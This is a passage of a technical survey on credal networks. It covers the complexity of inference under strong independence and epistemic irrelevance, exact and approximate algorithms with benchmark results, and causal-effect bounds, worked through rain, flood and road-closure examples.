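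The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rows. A chain of thirty true-or-false variables has 59 rows and 2^59 combinations, or about 6 × 10^17. If the variables have three values and each row's credal set is a hexagon, a chain of only three variables has seven rows and 6^7 = 279,936 combinations.

### Why the problem is multilinear

Write r for the probability of rain, f₁ and f₀ for the probability of a flood with and without rain, and c₁ and c₀ for the probability of closure with and without a flood. Then

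P(road closes) = c₀ + (c₁ − c₀)[r f₁ + (1 − r) f₀].

If we fix any four of these unknowns, the expression is linear in the fifth, so we can move the fifth to one end of its interval without lowering the result. Doing this for each unknown in turn shows that some combination of endpoints reaches the maximum. The same argument works for variables with more than two values, where we move each row to a corner of its credal set. It also works for conditional probabilities, because the bet that the generalised Bayes rule uses has an expected value of the same form.

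In the example, the best choices are easy to see because a flood always makes closure more likely. The upper probability of closure therefore uses the highest value in every row, which gives a flood a probability of 0.28 and closure a probability of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.396. Using the lowest value in every row gives the lower probability of closure, 0.136.

However, the expression multiplies unknowns from different tables, so it is multilinear, and the agent can't put it into a linear program. It can also have local maxima that aren't global. Suppose two coins land independently, each with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent wants the upper probability that they match. If both probabilities are 0.4, the coins match with probability 0.52. Raising either one alone to 0.7 lowers this to 0.46, but raising both gives 0.58. An agent that improved one row at a time could therefore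 stop at 0.52.

Inference is hard because there are many combinations of distributions to choose from and many terms to add up for each combination. Cozman, de Campos and colleagues (2004), in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments*, separate these two difficulties using a chain of five three-valued variables. In full, the probability of one value of the last variable is a sum of 81 products, each with five factors. Adding unknowns for the probabilities of the intermediate variables reduces this to 30 products of two factors each. This avoids long sums in chains, but the agent still has to choose a distribution for each row of the conditional probability tables.

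### Complexity results

Complexity theorists study inference as a yes-or-no problem: deciding whether the upper probability of an event, given some evidence, exceeds a stated threshold. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. A polytree has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A tree is a polytree in which each variable has at most one parent. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

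| Network | One distribution in each row | A credal set in each row |
|---|---|---|
| Any graph | PP-complete | complete for NP with a PP oracle |
| Bounded treewidth | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Polytree, variables with up to three values | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Tree, one three-valued variable and the rest two-valued | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Polytree, all variables two-valued | polynomial | polynomial |
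| Tree, no evidence | polynomial | polynomial |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The problems in the middle rows belong to NP because a list of extreme points, one for each row of the conditional probability tables, is a short proof of a "yes" answer. An ordinary Bayesian network algorithm can check this proof in polynomial time on these graphs. On a general graph, the check is PP-complete, so the problem belongs to NP with a PP oracle.

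Cozman and colleagues sketched a proof that the general problem is also hard for this class, and *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* gives the proof in full. The proof starts from a logical formula whose propositions fall into two groups. The problem is to decide whether some assignment to the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the second. The network has a root variable for each proposition. Roots in the first group may have any probability of being true from 0 to 1, while those in the second have probability 1/2. Further variables compute each "and", "or" and "not", and the last one gives the truth value of the whole formula. The upper probability that the formula is true exceeds 1/2 exactly when the required assignment to the first group exists.

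For example, suppose the formula requires at least two of x, y and z to be true, and only x is in the first group. Three of the four assignments to y and z satisfy the formula when x is true, and one does when x is false. The probability that the formula is true therefore lies between 1/4 and 3/4. With a thousand propositions in the first group, there are 2^1000 settings to consider, and each one requires counting the assignments to the second group that satisfy the formula.

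According to *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024), the hardest problems in this class also include finding the most probable values of some variables in an ordinary Bayesian network when the others are unobserved. Cozman and colleagues conclude that inference in credal networks is no harder than tasks people already attempt with Bayesian networks. This is fair for general graphs, but it doesn't help an agent that chose a tree to make inference fast.

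Choosing actions can be harder still. Mauá and Cozman report that checking whether one value of a single variable is maximal or E-admissible is at least as hard as computing a bound. An agent that chooses values for several variables by maximin must search over its own choices and, for each choice, over the distributions that might be worst. This problem is hard for NP with an NP oracle, even in polytrees. On general graphs, the agent also has to add up exponentially many terms inside both searches.

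### How a tree encodes a combinatorial problem

The most surprising row of the table is the tree with a single three-valued variable. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*, prove that inference in such a tree is hard by using it to solve the partition problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can be split this way because 1 + 2 = 3.

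The first step is to divide each number by half the total, so the scaled numbers add up to 2 and each group in an equal split adds up to 1. Here half the total is 3, and the scaled numbers are 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The root of the tree has three equally likely states, which we can call left, right and neutral. Each number v on the scaled list gets a child of the root, which is either on or off. With w = 2^(−v), the child is on with probability

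- w/(1 + w) if the root is left,
- 1/(1 + w) if the root is right,
- 1/2 if the root is neutral.

All of these probabilities are precise. Each child also has a sensor, and only the sensors' probabilities are imprecise. A sensor sounds with a probability between ε and 1 if its child is on, and with a probability between ε and 1 if its child is off, where ε is a tiny positive number. The evidence is that every sensor has sounded, and the agent wants the upper probability that the root is neutral.

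Mauá and colleagues show that the agent only needs to consider two settings for each sensor. In the first, the sensor always sounds when its child is on and almost never when the child is off. In the second, it always sounds when the child is off and almost never when the child is on. Under the first setting, the sound is strong evidence that the child is on, so it multiplies the likelihood of left by about w/(1 + w) and that of right by about 1/(1 + w). The second setting swaps these two factors. Both settings multiply the likelihood of neutral by about 1/2.

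So each sensor puts the extra factor w on either left or right, and choosing its setting assigns its number to one of two groups. Let s be the sum of the scaled numbers in the left group. Because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, the likelihood of left is proportional to 2^(−s) and that of right to 2^(−(2 − s)). The likelihood of neutral is the same for every choice, so the agent makes neutral as probable as possible by minimising 2^(−s) + 2^(−(2 − s)). This sum reaches its minimum of 1 when s = 1, which is an equal split.

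The table shows the four ways to split the example. Swapping left and right makes no difference, so these four cover all eight combinations of settings.

| Split | Sums | 2^(−s) + 2^(−(2 − s)) | Probability of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing and {1, 2, 3} | 0 and 6 | 1.250 | 0.305 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1 and 5 | 1.109 | 0.331 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 2 and 4 | 1.027 | 0.348 |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 3 and 3 | 1.000 | 0.354 |

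We can calculate in advance that an equal split would give a probability of 0.354, so an algorithm that computed the upper probability exactly would reveal whether an equal split exists. The numbers 1, 1 and 4 have no equal split, and their upper probability is lower than an equal split would give. The last step of the proof shows that this difference is always large enough to detect after rounding the powers of 2 to fractions of reasonable length. The result also holds when every probability in the network is positive.

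The same difficulty arises when an agent updates on imprecise likelihoods with three hypotheses, where the best choice for one reading depends on the choices for all the others. It arises here even though the rows of a credal network vary separately, because the variable between the root and each sensor ties together the sensor's likelihoods under left, right and neutral. If the sensors were attached directly to the root, the agent could set the likelihood under each state separately, and the problem would be easy. This is why bounding the probability of a class takes polynomial time in a naive Bayes classifier, where every observed feature depends directly on the class. The problem would also be easy if the root had only two states, because the agent could then maximise the odds one sensor at a time.

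Inference in polytrees is hard even without evidence. Another proof by Mauá and colleagues encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers, scaled to total 2, into two groups with equal sums. A chain of three-valued variables, with one step per number, starts with equal probabilities for its three states. At each step, a separate two-valued root, whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1, determines whether the first or the second state loses some of its probability to the third. If the numbers that reduce the first state sum to s, the third state ends with probability 1 − [2^(−s) + 2^(−(2 − s))]/3. Its maximum is 2/3 if an equal split exists, and lower otherwise.

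Every credal set in both proofs has at most two extreme points, so even a short, finite description of each local set doesn't make inference tractable.

### What has to be bounded

The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are large. With thirty ten-digit numbers, splitting them into two groups with nearly equal sums, rather than exactly equal ones, changes the sum of powers in the proof by less than one part in 10^20. An agent rarely needs a probability that precise, so the hardness of exact inference in trees doesn't rule out a good approximation.

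Mauá and colleagues report that an approximation scheme exists if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded. It runs in time polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/ε, where ε is now the error tolerance. According to Mauá and colleagues, de Campos and Cozman proved in 2005 that without a bound on the number of values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bound on its error, even in polytrees, unless P = NP.

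The following construction shows why many-valued variables make even approximate inference hard. Take a formula with m clauses, each requiring at least one of its propositions to have a particular truth value. Each proposition is a root variable whose probability of being true can be anything from 0 to 1. A chain of variables has one state for each clause, plus a state called "satisfied". The chain starts at a clause chosen uniformly at random and goes through the propositions one by one. It moves to "satisfied" if the proposition's value satisfies the clause, and otherwise stays where it is. Setting every root's probability to 0 or 1 fixes the truth values, and the final probability of "satisfied" is then the share of clauses they satisfy. Its upper probability is 1 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and at most 1 − 1/m if none does. For a thousand clauses, the difference is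 at least 0.001, which is far larger than 10^(−20). An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with 1/ε could detect this difference, and would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Treewidth has to be bounded for a different reason, which also applies to Bayesian networks. If each proposition in a formula is independently true with probability 1/2, the probability that the formula is true is positive exactly when some assignment satisfies it. Any algorithm that approximated this probability within a fixed factor would have to distinguish zero from a positive number, and would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

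The number of extreme points matters less. Limiting it to two doesn't make exact inference easy, as the tree shows. An agent that bounds the number of values per variable also doesn't need a separate limit on extreme points, because with any fixed number of values, the number of extreme points is at most polynomial in the number of constraints. For example, the credal set of a three-valued variable is a polygon, which has no more extreme points than constraints.

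Mauá and colleagues describe how to replace a credal set that has k extreme points with a precise probability table and a new parent variable that has k values. Each value of the parent selects one extreme point, and the parent's own probabilities are unrestricted. All the imprecision in the network can be moved into such parents, so inference becomes a search for their best values in an otherwise ordinary Bayesian network.

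### How the specification language changes the cost

Restricting what the tables can express is another way to make inference easier. Cozman and Mauá (2015), in *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*, study networks of true-or-false variables in which each variable either has no parents and a probability interval, or is defined by a logical formula over its parents. In their example, a health condition occurs when two risk factors are both present. The first factor has a probability of at least 1/2, and the second has a probability between 1/4 and 1/3. The condition causes an illness if a third factor, with probability 1/5, is also present.

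If the formulas use only "and", the bounds are simple products. The illness has a lower probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/40 and an upper probability of 1 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. Cozman and Mauá prove that inference takes polynomial time in every network of this kind, whatever its graph, as long as every observed variable is true. If an "and" is true, all of its inputs must be true, so the agent can fix their values and remove them, which leaves a product of independent probabilities. The formulas may also use "not", but only in front of variables that have probability intervals.

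Small additions to the language remove this advantage. Inference is again complete for NP with a PP oracle if the language also allows "or", or allows "not" in front of any variable. If the evidence can set variables to false, the problem is PP-hard even when every probability is precise.

Cozman and Mauá also study rules that apply to many individuals at once, such as "each person has the second risk factor with a probability between 1/4 and 1/3". The unknown probability could be the same for everyone, or it could differ from person to person. With two such intervals and thirty people, there are four combinations of endpoints in the first case and 2^60 in the second. For a fixed set of rules and a growing population, they find that inference is PP-complete when the probabilities are shared, the same as for a Bayesian network, and complete for NP with a PP oracle when each person has their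 own.

The proof for shared probabilities considers only the endpoints of each interval, which isn't always enough. If two people share a probability of illness between 0.1 and 0.9, the chance that exactly one of them is ill is 0.18 at both endpoints but 0.5 at the midpoint. A shared probability can appear several times in the same product, so the argument for moving each unknown to an endpoint no longer applies. The agent would also have to search the values in between, but with two shared intervals it would still have only two unknowns, however many people there were.

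## Algorithms for credal networks under strong independence

No algorithm can be both fast and exact on every credal network unless P = NP, but many networks are much easier than the ones in the hardness proofs. An agent can use an exact method and hope that its network is one of the easier ones, or accept approximate bounds. Approximate methods return an interval that is either inside the true one (inner methods) or contains it (outer methods).

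| Method | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | extreme points | exact |
| Variable elimination with pruning | extreme points | exact |
| Variable elimination with rounding | extreme points | inner, within a chosen factor |
| 2U | intervals, in a polytree of two-valued variables | exact |
| Interval propagation | intervals | outer |
| Loopy 2U | intervals, in any graph of two-valued variables | no guarantee |
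| Branch and bound, integer programming | extreme points | exact, or an inner and an outer bound if stopped early |
| Iterated linear programs | constraints | inner |
| Belief functions | intervals, in a chain | outer, under a condition |

### Enumeration and elimination

The simplest exact method builds an ordinary Bayesian network from each combination of local extreme points and keeps the lowest and highest answers. This is easy for the 32 networks of the flood example, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (Rocha and Cozman, 2013) gives an example with four variables, one of which has the other three as parents. Each variable has three values and each credal set has three extreme points, so there are 3^30 combinations, or about 200 trillion.

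Most of the Bayesian networks that a credal network represents share most of their calculations. Variable elimination, a standard algorithm for Bayesian networks, removes one variable at a time. It multiplies the tables that mention the variable, sums over the variable's values and stores the result as a new table. In a credal network, each table becomes a set of possible tables, so combining a set of ten with a set of twenty can produce 200 tables. The algorithm therefore discards any table that cannot lead to the best answer.

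In the flood example, the road closes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if there is a flood and between 0.1 and 0.2 if there isn't. These intervals give four possible tables. To find the upper probability of closure, the algorithm keeps only the table with 0.9 and 0.2, because no other table makes closure more probable in either case. It then combines this table with each of the four choices for the flood and keeps the result with the highest probabilities of closure, which are 0.48 if it rains and 0.27 if it doesn't. The two choices for rain then give 0.333 and 0.396, so the upper probability is 0.396. The algorithm computes ten tables instead of solving 32 networks.

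Pruning is less effective when there is evidence. The algorithm then has to keep pairs of tables, one for the case where the evidence and the query both hold and one for the case where the evidence holds but the query doesn't. It can discard a pair only if another pair is at least as high everywhere in the first table and at least as low everywhere in the second. If one choice makes the evidence more probable than another choice does, both with and without the query, the algorithm has to keep both pairs.

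An alternative is to discard only the tables that are mixtures of others. Rocha and Cozman found that this rarely removed many once the tables had about six or more dimensions.

### The 2U algorithm

The 2U (for "2-Updating") algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998, gives exact bounds for polytrees of two-valued variables. Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues report in *Generalized Loopy 2U* that its running time is linear in the size of the input. The algorithm works because a credal set for a two-valued variable is an interval, so each variable needs to send its neighbours only two numbers.

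Without evidence, we compute the bounds in the direction of the arrows. In the flood example, the rain variable's interval of 0.3 to 0.6 gives a flood probability between 0.06 and 0.28, which gives the same bounds on the probability of closure as before, 0.136 and 0.396.

Now suppose the agent learns that the road has closed. This evidence travels against the arrows as a likelihood ratio:

1. Closure is between 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable with a flood as without one. The road variable sends these two numbers to the flood variable.
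2. If the ratio is Λ, closure is (1 + f₁(Λ − 1))/(1 + f₀(Λ − 1)) times as probable with rain as without it, where f₁ is the probability of a flood with rain (0.2 to 0.4) and f₀ the probability without it (0 to 0.1). Trying both ends of every interval gives a range from 1.2 to 4.2, which the flood variable sends to the rain variable.
3. The prior odds of rain are between 3/7 and 3/2. Multiplying them by the new ratio gives posterior odds between 0.51 and 6.3, so the probability of rain is between 0.34 and 0.86.

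The algorithm combines the interval from above, 0.06 to 0.28, with the ratio from below, 3.5 to 9, to get a flood probability between 0.18 and 0.78.

If a variable has several parents, the algorithm tries every combination of the endpoints of the parents' intervals. For the two coins whose probabilities of heads are each between 0.4 and 0.7, the probability of a match is between 0.46 and 0.58. With k parents there are 2^k combinations, but the variable's table already has 2^k rows, so the running time is reasonable relative to the size of the input.

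When a variable has three values, its probability intervals may no longer determine its credal set. The triangle described earlier has the same intervals as the hexagon, but gives the example bet a lower expectation of 3.5 instead of 3. An algorithm that receives only the triangle's intervals has to allow for the whole hexagon, so its bounds for the variable's children can be too wide. Passing on the whole triangle would avoid this error, but the number of corners can multiply at every step, and inference in polytrees with three-valued variables is NP-hard.

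Tessem's A/R algorithm propagates intervals despite the error this introduces, and tightens them using the fact that probabilities sum to 1. It is fast and produces outer bounds.

### Networks with loops

If the graph has loops, the agent can still run 2U by passing the messages repeatedly until they stop changing, a method called loopy 2U. It always converged in numerical tests, but nobody had proved that it must. Its intervals can be wrong in either direction because evidence that travels around a loop can be counted twice.

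Antonucci and colleagues extended loopy 2U to variables with more than two values. Their method first moves all the imprecision into extra parent variables that select extreme points. It then replaces each variable with several two-valued ones. For example, a four-valued variable becomes two bits. Both steps preserve the exact answer, so the only error comes from the loops. However, the conversion creates loops even in a polytree, because both bits of a parent are linked to both bits of its child.

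They compared the method with an exact algorithm on 13 groups of networks, which included random graphs with 10 to 50 variables and the well-known Alarm and Insurance networks. The method's mean square error was between 0.011 and 0.024, which was lower than that of a local search in seven groups and higher in the other six. A mean square error of 0.02 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.14 in a probability, which is large enough to change many decisions. The method's main advantage is that it scales well, handling networks of 100 variables when the local search could not solve any with more than 80.

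### Branch and bound

An exact algorithm can save time by ruling out many combinations at once. Suppose a search for the upper probability of closure has already found a network that gives 0.396. If rain has its lowest probability, 0.3, the probability of closure is at most 0.333, whatever the other four choices are. The search can therefore skip all 16 networks with that value for rain.

Rocha and Cozman organise this search as a tree in *Inference in Credal Networks with Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*. At each branching point, the algorithm picks one local credal set and creates a branch for each of its extreme points. It then runs A/R on each branch to get an outer bound, and abandons the branch if the bound is no better than the best value found so far. Once every set has a chosen extreme point, the result is an ordinary Bayesian network, which the algorithm solves exactly.

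The table gives their results for one query in a polytree with 13 variables.

| Values per variable | Extreme points per set | Possible combinations | Average points visited in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.1 million | 5,499 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.5 billion | 284,912 |
| 4 | 2 | 34 billion | 559,255 |

For the four-variable network with 200 trillion combinations, the search visited only 243 points on average. The order of branching also affects how many points the search visits. In a network for diagnosing why a car won't start, the algorithm visited 1.1 million points when it branched first on the credal sets nearest the query, and 4.5 million when it began with the farthest ones.

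The agent can also stop the search early. The best network found so far gives an inner bound, and the highest outer bound among the unexplored branches limits how much better the true answer could be. In the second row of the table, stopping after 30,000 points gave an average relative error of 0.7 per cent, and stopping after 150,000 gave 0.13 per cent. The queries in these tests did not condition on any evidence, which makes them easier.

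### Integer programming

The agent can translate the problem for a general-purpose solver instead of writing a special search. *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming* (de Campos and Cozman, 2007) does this in two steps.

The first step breaks the long products into products of two factors. In the flood example, the probability of closure is r times the probability of closure given rain, plus 1 − r times the probability of closure given no rain. A similar equation one step further down defines each of those conditional probabilities. Every product then contains one number from a local table and at most one new unknown.

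The second step removes the products. Each row of a table gets a set of switches, one for each extreme point, and exactly one switch is 1 while the others are 0. The remaining products multiply a switch b by an unknown x between 0 and 1. The solver can replace such a product with a new unknown y that satisfies

0 ≤ y ≤ b and x − 1 + b ≤ y ≤ x.

The first condition makes y equal 0 if b = 0, and the second makes y equal x if b = 1. So y always equals the product of b and x, even though all the conditions are linear. The result is a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1, which standard software can solve by branch and bound.

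For polytrees, the translation takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting program can still take exponential time. The translation also requires lists of extreme points. An agent that stores constraints instead can give the products directly to a multilinear programming solver, but Mauá and Cozman report that such solvers are slower and numerically unstable.

### Rounding to keep the sets of tables small

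Variable elimination becomes slow when pruning leaves too many tables, many of which may be nearly identical. In *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) group similar tables and keep only one from each group.

The algorithm divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into cells whose endpoints differ by a factor α, slightly above 1, and gives zero its own cell. With α = 1.1, for example, one cell runs from 0.467 to 0.513 and another from 0.263 to 0.290. The tables (0.48, 0.27) and (0.47, 0.265) then fall into the same cells, so the algorithm can drop one.

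Each time the algorithm combines two sets, an entry can change by at most a factor of α. For n variables, each entry is therefore off by at most a factor of α^n, and the ratio of two entries by at most α^(2n). Setting α = 1 + ε/(4n) keeps the final upper probability within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. The result is an inner bound, because every table the algorithm keeps comes from an actual choice of extreme points.

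The number of cells for one entry is polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. If the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, each table has a bounded number of entries, so the number of groups is also polynomial. The method is therefore a fully polynomial approximation scheme, which means that its running time is polynomial in the input length and 1/ε.

But the polynomial can be enormous. With 20 variables and ε = 0.1, α is 1.00125, and covering the numbers from one in a million to 1 takes about 11,000 cells. A pair of tables for one four-valued variable has eight entries, so there are about 10^32 possible groups. If each variable has only two candidate tables, plain enumeration checks just 2^20 combinations, or about a million, so the polynomial guarantee is worse.

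Mauá and colleagues ran the scheme with ε = 0.1 on random networks and compared it with exact elimination and integer programming. They observed every variable without children, queried a variable without parents, and allowed 12 hours of computing time. The table gives the share of networks each method solved and its median time on those networks.

| Network | Exact elimination | With rounding | Integer programming |
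|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 20 variables, 4 values, 2 tables each | 96%, 89 s | 96%, 73 s | 13%, 29,022 s |
| Polytree, 20 variables, 4 values, 2 tables each | 100%, 39 s | 100%, 32 s | 0% |
| Polytree, 20 variables, 4 values, 4 tables each | 6%, 20,669 s | 6%, 13,484 s | 36%, 5,393 s |
| General graph, 10 variables, 4 values, 4 tables each | 100%, 248 s | 100%, 238 s | 3%, 8,459 s |
| General graph, 30 variables, 2 values, 2 tables each | 26%, 8,560 s | 30%, 4,032 s | 3%, 9,484 s |

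Rounding made little difference. In the fourth row, it only reduced the average size of the largest set from 46,147 to 42,664 pairs of tables, and finding the duplicates also took time. The scheme matters mainly as a proof that good approximations can be computed in polynomial time.

Exact elimination did much better than integer programming in most groups, though not in the third row. Mauá and colleagues suspect that numerical problems worsened the integer solver's results. None of the three methods was reliable on the largest networks, which had only 30 variables.

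### Optimising one variable at a time

The probability of a query is linear in the tables of any one variable when all the others are fixed. Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making*, use this to turn inference into a series of linear programs. The algorithm starts from any choice of distributions, finds the best tables for one variable at a time, and stops when changing any single variable's tables no longer improves the answer. It works directly from constraints, so it does not need to list extreme points.

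The result is an inner bound because it comes from a member of the credal set, but it may not be the best one because the search can stop at a local maximum. For the two coins, the search finds the correct upper probability of a match, 0.58, if both probabilities of heads start at 0.55, but stops at 0.52 if both start at 0.45. Starting from several points makes missing the correct value less likely but can't rule it out.

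*CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021) provides a benchmark of 378 random credal networks with exact answers for measuring such errors. It also tests a method that limits the number of extreme points in each set during variable elimination. Whenever a set has more than k extreme points, the method repeatedly replaces the two closest with their midpoint until k remain. In the hexagon, for example, merging (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) gives (0.25, 0.6, 0.15), which raises the lower expectation of the example bet from 3 to 3.25. The midpoint always lies inside the original set, so this method also gives inner bounds.

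| Method | Root-mean-square error | Speed-up over exact elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated linear programs | 0.0058 | 32 times |
| Merging down to 10 points | 0.0011 | 87 times |
| Merging down to 5 points | 0.0045 | 147 times |

These errors are small enough for most decisions. But the networks have at most ten variables, each with two or three values, because Cabañas and Antonucci needed exact answers to compare with. In larger networks the agent would merge points many more times, and there is no bound on how the errors accumulate.

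### Conservative bounds from belief functions

An agent that uses maximin to guarantee itself a minimum reward needs outer bounds. In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) look for fast outer bounds in chains. They convert each variable's probability intervals into a belief function, which can assign mass to sets of values as well as single values.

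In the flood example, rain gets a mass of 0.3, no rain gets 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 goes to "rain or no rain". The lower probability of a flood is the sum of these masses, each multiplied by the lower probability of a flood for every value in its group. The undecided mass of 0.3 is therefore multiplied by both 0.2 and 0, as if the agent could count on a flood only when it would happen both with rain and, independently, without it. A credal network would multiply this mass only by the smaller of the two numbers. The product of the two is never larger than the smaller one, so the bound is cautious.

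The method gives a flood a probability between 0.06 and 0.298, compared with the exact interval of 0.06 to 0.28. One step later, it gives closure a probability between 0.129 and 0.413, compared with the exact interval of 0.136 to 0.396.

With more than two values, several belief functions can match the same intervals, and some of them give bounds that aren't conservative. Sangalli and colleagues give an example in which a variable has four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the lower probabilities of an event given these values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. One matching belief function puts 0.2 on each value, 0.1 on the first two together and 0.1 on the last two together. It gives the event a lower probability of 0.54, which is above the true value of 0.52.

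Sangalli and colleagues prove that one choice is always conservative. It gives each value its lower probability and divides the rest of the mass between the group of all the values and the groups that leave out exactly one. This is possible only if the intervals are wide enough. For n values, the sum of the upper probabilities plus n − 2 times the sum of the lower ones must be at least n − 1. The hexagon's intervals meet this condition, since 1.5 + 0.6 is more than 2, but those in the four-value example don't.

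They conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be useful. Exact bounds for chains without evidence can be computed in polynomial time, so chains are a test case for networks where exact inference is hard, and the poor results on chains are discouraging.

### Credal sum-product networks

Another approach is to choose a model whose structure makes inference easy. A sum-product network stores a distribution as a circuit. Its product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and its sum nodes take weighted averages of different distributions over the same variables. In a credal sum-product network, the weights at each sum node can vary within a credal set.

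Suppose the weather is stormy with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A flood has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 in a storm, and between 0 and 0.1 otherwise. A power cut has a probability between 0.05 and 0.5 in either case, and is independent of floods once the weather is known. To find the upper probability of both a flood and a power cut, the agent works from the bottom of the circuit to the top. The upper probability of both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in a storm and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 otherwise. At the top node, the agent gives the storm its highest probability, 0.6, and the result is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

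The algorithm makes one pass through the circuit and solves a small linear program at each sum node. The result is exact because all the numbers are nonnegative, so raising the value of one part never lowers the total.

Conditional probabilities are harder to compute. Suppose the agent learns that there is a power cut and wants the upper probability of a flood. This is highest when power cuts are common in storms and rare in calm weather, since a power cut is then evidence of a storm. With power-cut probabilities of 0.5 in storms and 0.05 in calm weather, the result is 0.122/0.32 ≈ 0.38, which is correct if the circuit has a separate power-cut node for each kind of weather. But if both branches share one node, because the power supply doesn't depend on the weather, the probability of a power cut must be the same in both. A power cut is then no evidence about the weather, and the true upper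 probability is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. A single pass that sets the shared node to 0.5 in one branch and 0.05 in the other gives an outer bound. The bound is exact if no two nodes share a part, or if the pass happens to set every shared part consistently.

An agent can't avoid the hardness of credal networks by rewriting them as circuits. In a circuit for the two coins, the second coin needs one sum node for when the first lands heads and another for when it lands tails. The pass sets the second coin's probability of heads separately at each node, so the upper probability that the coins match is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67 instead of 0.58. The circuit is therefore easier to use partly because it describes a larger set of distributions.

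### Bounding causal effects

Cabañas and Antonucci note that credal networks can also answer causal questions that data do not settle. Suppose a trial assigns a treatment at random, and 70 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The agent wants to know how many patients the treatment helps, that is, how many would recover with it but not without it. Patients fall into four types: those who recover either way, those who never recover, those the treatment helps and those it harms. The agent learns from the trial only that the first and third types together make up 70 per cent of patients, and the first and fourth 40 per cent.

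These are linear constraints on the distribution of a hidden variable, the patient's type, so they define a credal set, which here has two extreme points. At one, 10 per cent of patients recover either way, and the treatment helps 60 per cent and harms 30 per cent. At the other, 40 per cent recover either way, and the treatment helps 30 per cent and harms nobody. The treatment therefore helps between 30 and 60 per cent of patients.

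With several hidden variables, the problem becomes inference in a credal network. Suppose a drug affects recovery only through blood pressure. It raises the share of patients with low pressure from 40 to 70 per cent, and patients recover with probability 0.8 if their pressure is low and 0.5 if it is high. Assume also that how a patient's pressure responds to the drug is independent of how their recovery depends on pressure. The drug helps a patient if it lowers their pressure and they recover only with low pressure, or if it raises their pressure and they recover only with high pressure. The probability of this is a sum of two products, each with one factor from the credal set for pressure response and one from the credal set for recovery, and it lies between 0.09 and 0.36. Data on the drug and recovery alone would give an upper bound of 0.38.

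The main difficulty is the number of types. A yes-or-no outcome with one yes-or-no cause has four types, with three causes it has 256, and with five it has more than four billion. Larger models therefore need approximate algorithms, and of these, only outer methods can show that a drug does not harm many patients.

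## Choosing the worst case locally: trees, Markov chains and robust planning

Under strong independence, the agent must use the same distribution for a given row of a table in every situation where that row applies. This is why inference is hard even in small trees. If the worst distribution for a row can differ from one history to the next, the joint credal set is larger and its bounds are wider, but the bounds are much easier to compute. The agent starts with the worst case for the last variable and works backwards, solving one small problem at a time. Fast algorithms for credal trees, Markov chains and robust planning all rely on this.

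### Epistemic irrelevance

A variable X is epistemically irrelevant to Y if learning X leaves the agent's bounds on Y unchanged. A credal network can use this condition in place of strong independence. Once the agent knows a variable's parents, learning any other non-descendant must then leave the bounds on that variable unchanged.

*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* gives an example of how the two conditions differ. Two coins each have a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.5, and the agent wants the lower probability that they match. Under strong independence it is 1/2. Under epistemic irrelevance it is 5/11, reached when two heads have probability 2/11 and each of the other three outcomes has probability 3/11. The coins are then slightly correlated, since the second lands heads with probability 0.4 if the first landed heads and 0.5 if it landed tails. But both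 numbers lie in the original interval, so an agent that knows only the interval learns nothing about the second coin from seeing the first.

In *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets*, De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010) argue that strong independence suits an agent who believes in one correct Bayesian network but doesn't know its exact probabilities. If an expert's beliefs are themselves imprecise, with no exact network behind them, strong independence can give bounds that are too narrow. Unlike ordinary independence, epistemic irrelevance can hold in only one direction, so X can be irrelevant to Y while Y is relevant to X.

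### Working backwards through a tree

De Cooman and colleagues give an exact algorithm for trees under epistemic irrelevance. We can apply it to the earlier chain, where rain can cause a flood and a flood can close a road. The road has closed, and the agent wants bounds on the probability of rain.

1. The road closes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if there is a flood, and between 0.1 and 0.2 if there isn't.
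2. A flood has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 if it rains. The probability of closure given rain is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 and at most 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Without rain, a flood has a probability of at most 0.1, and the same calculation gives a range from 0.1 to 0.27.
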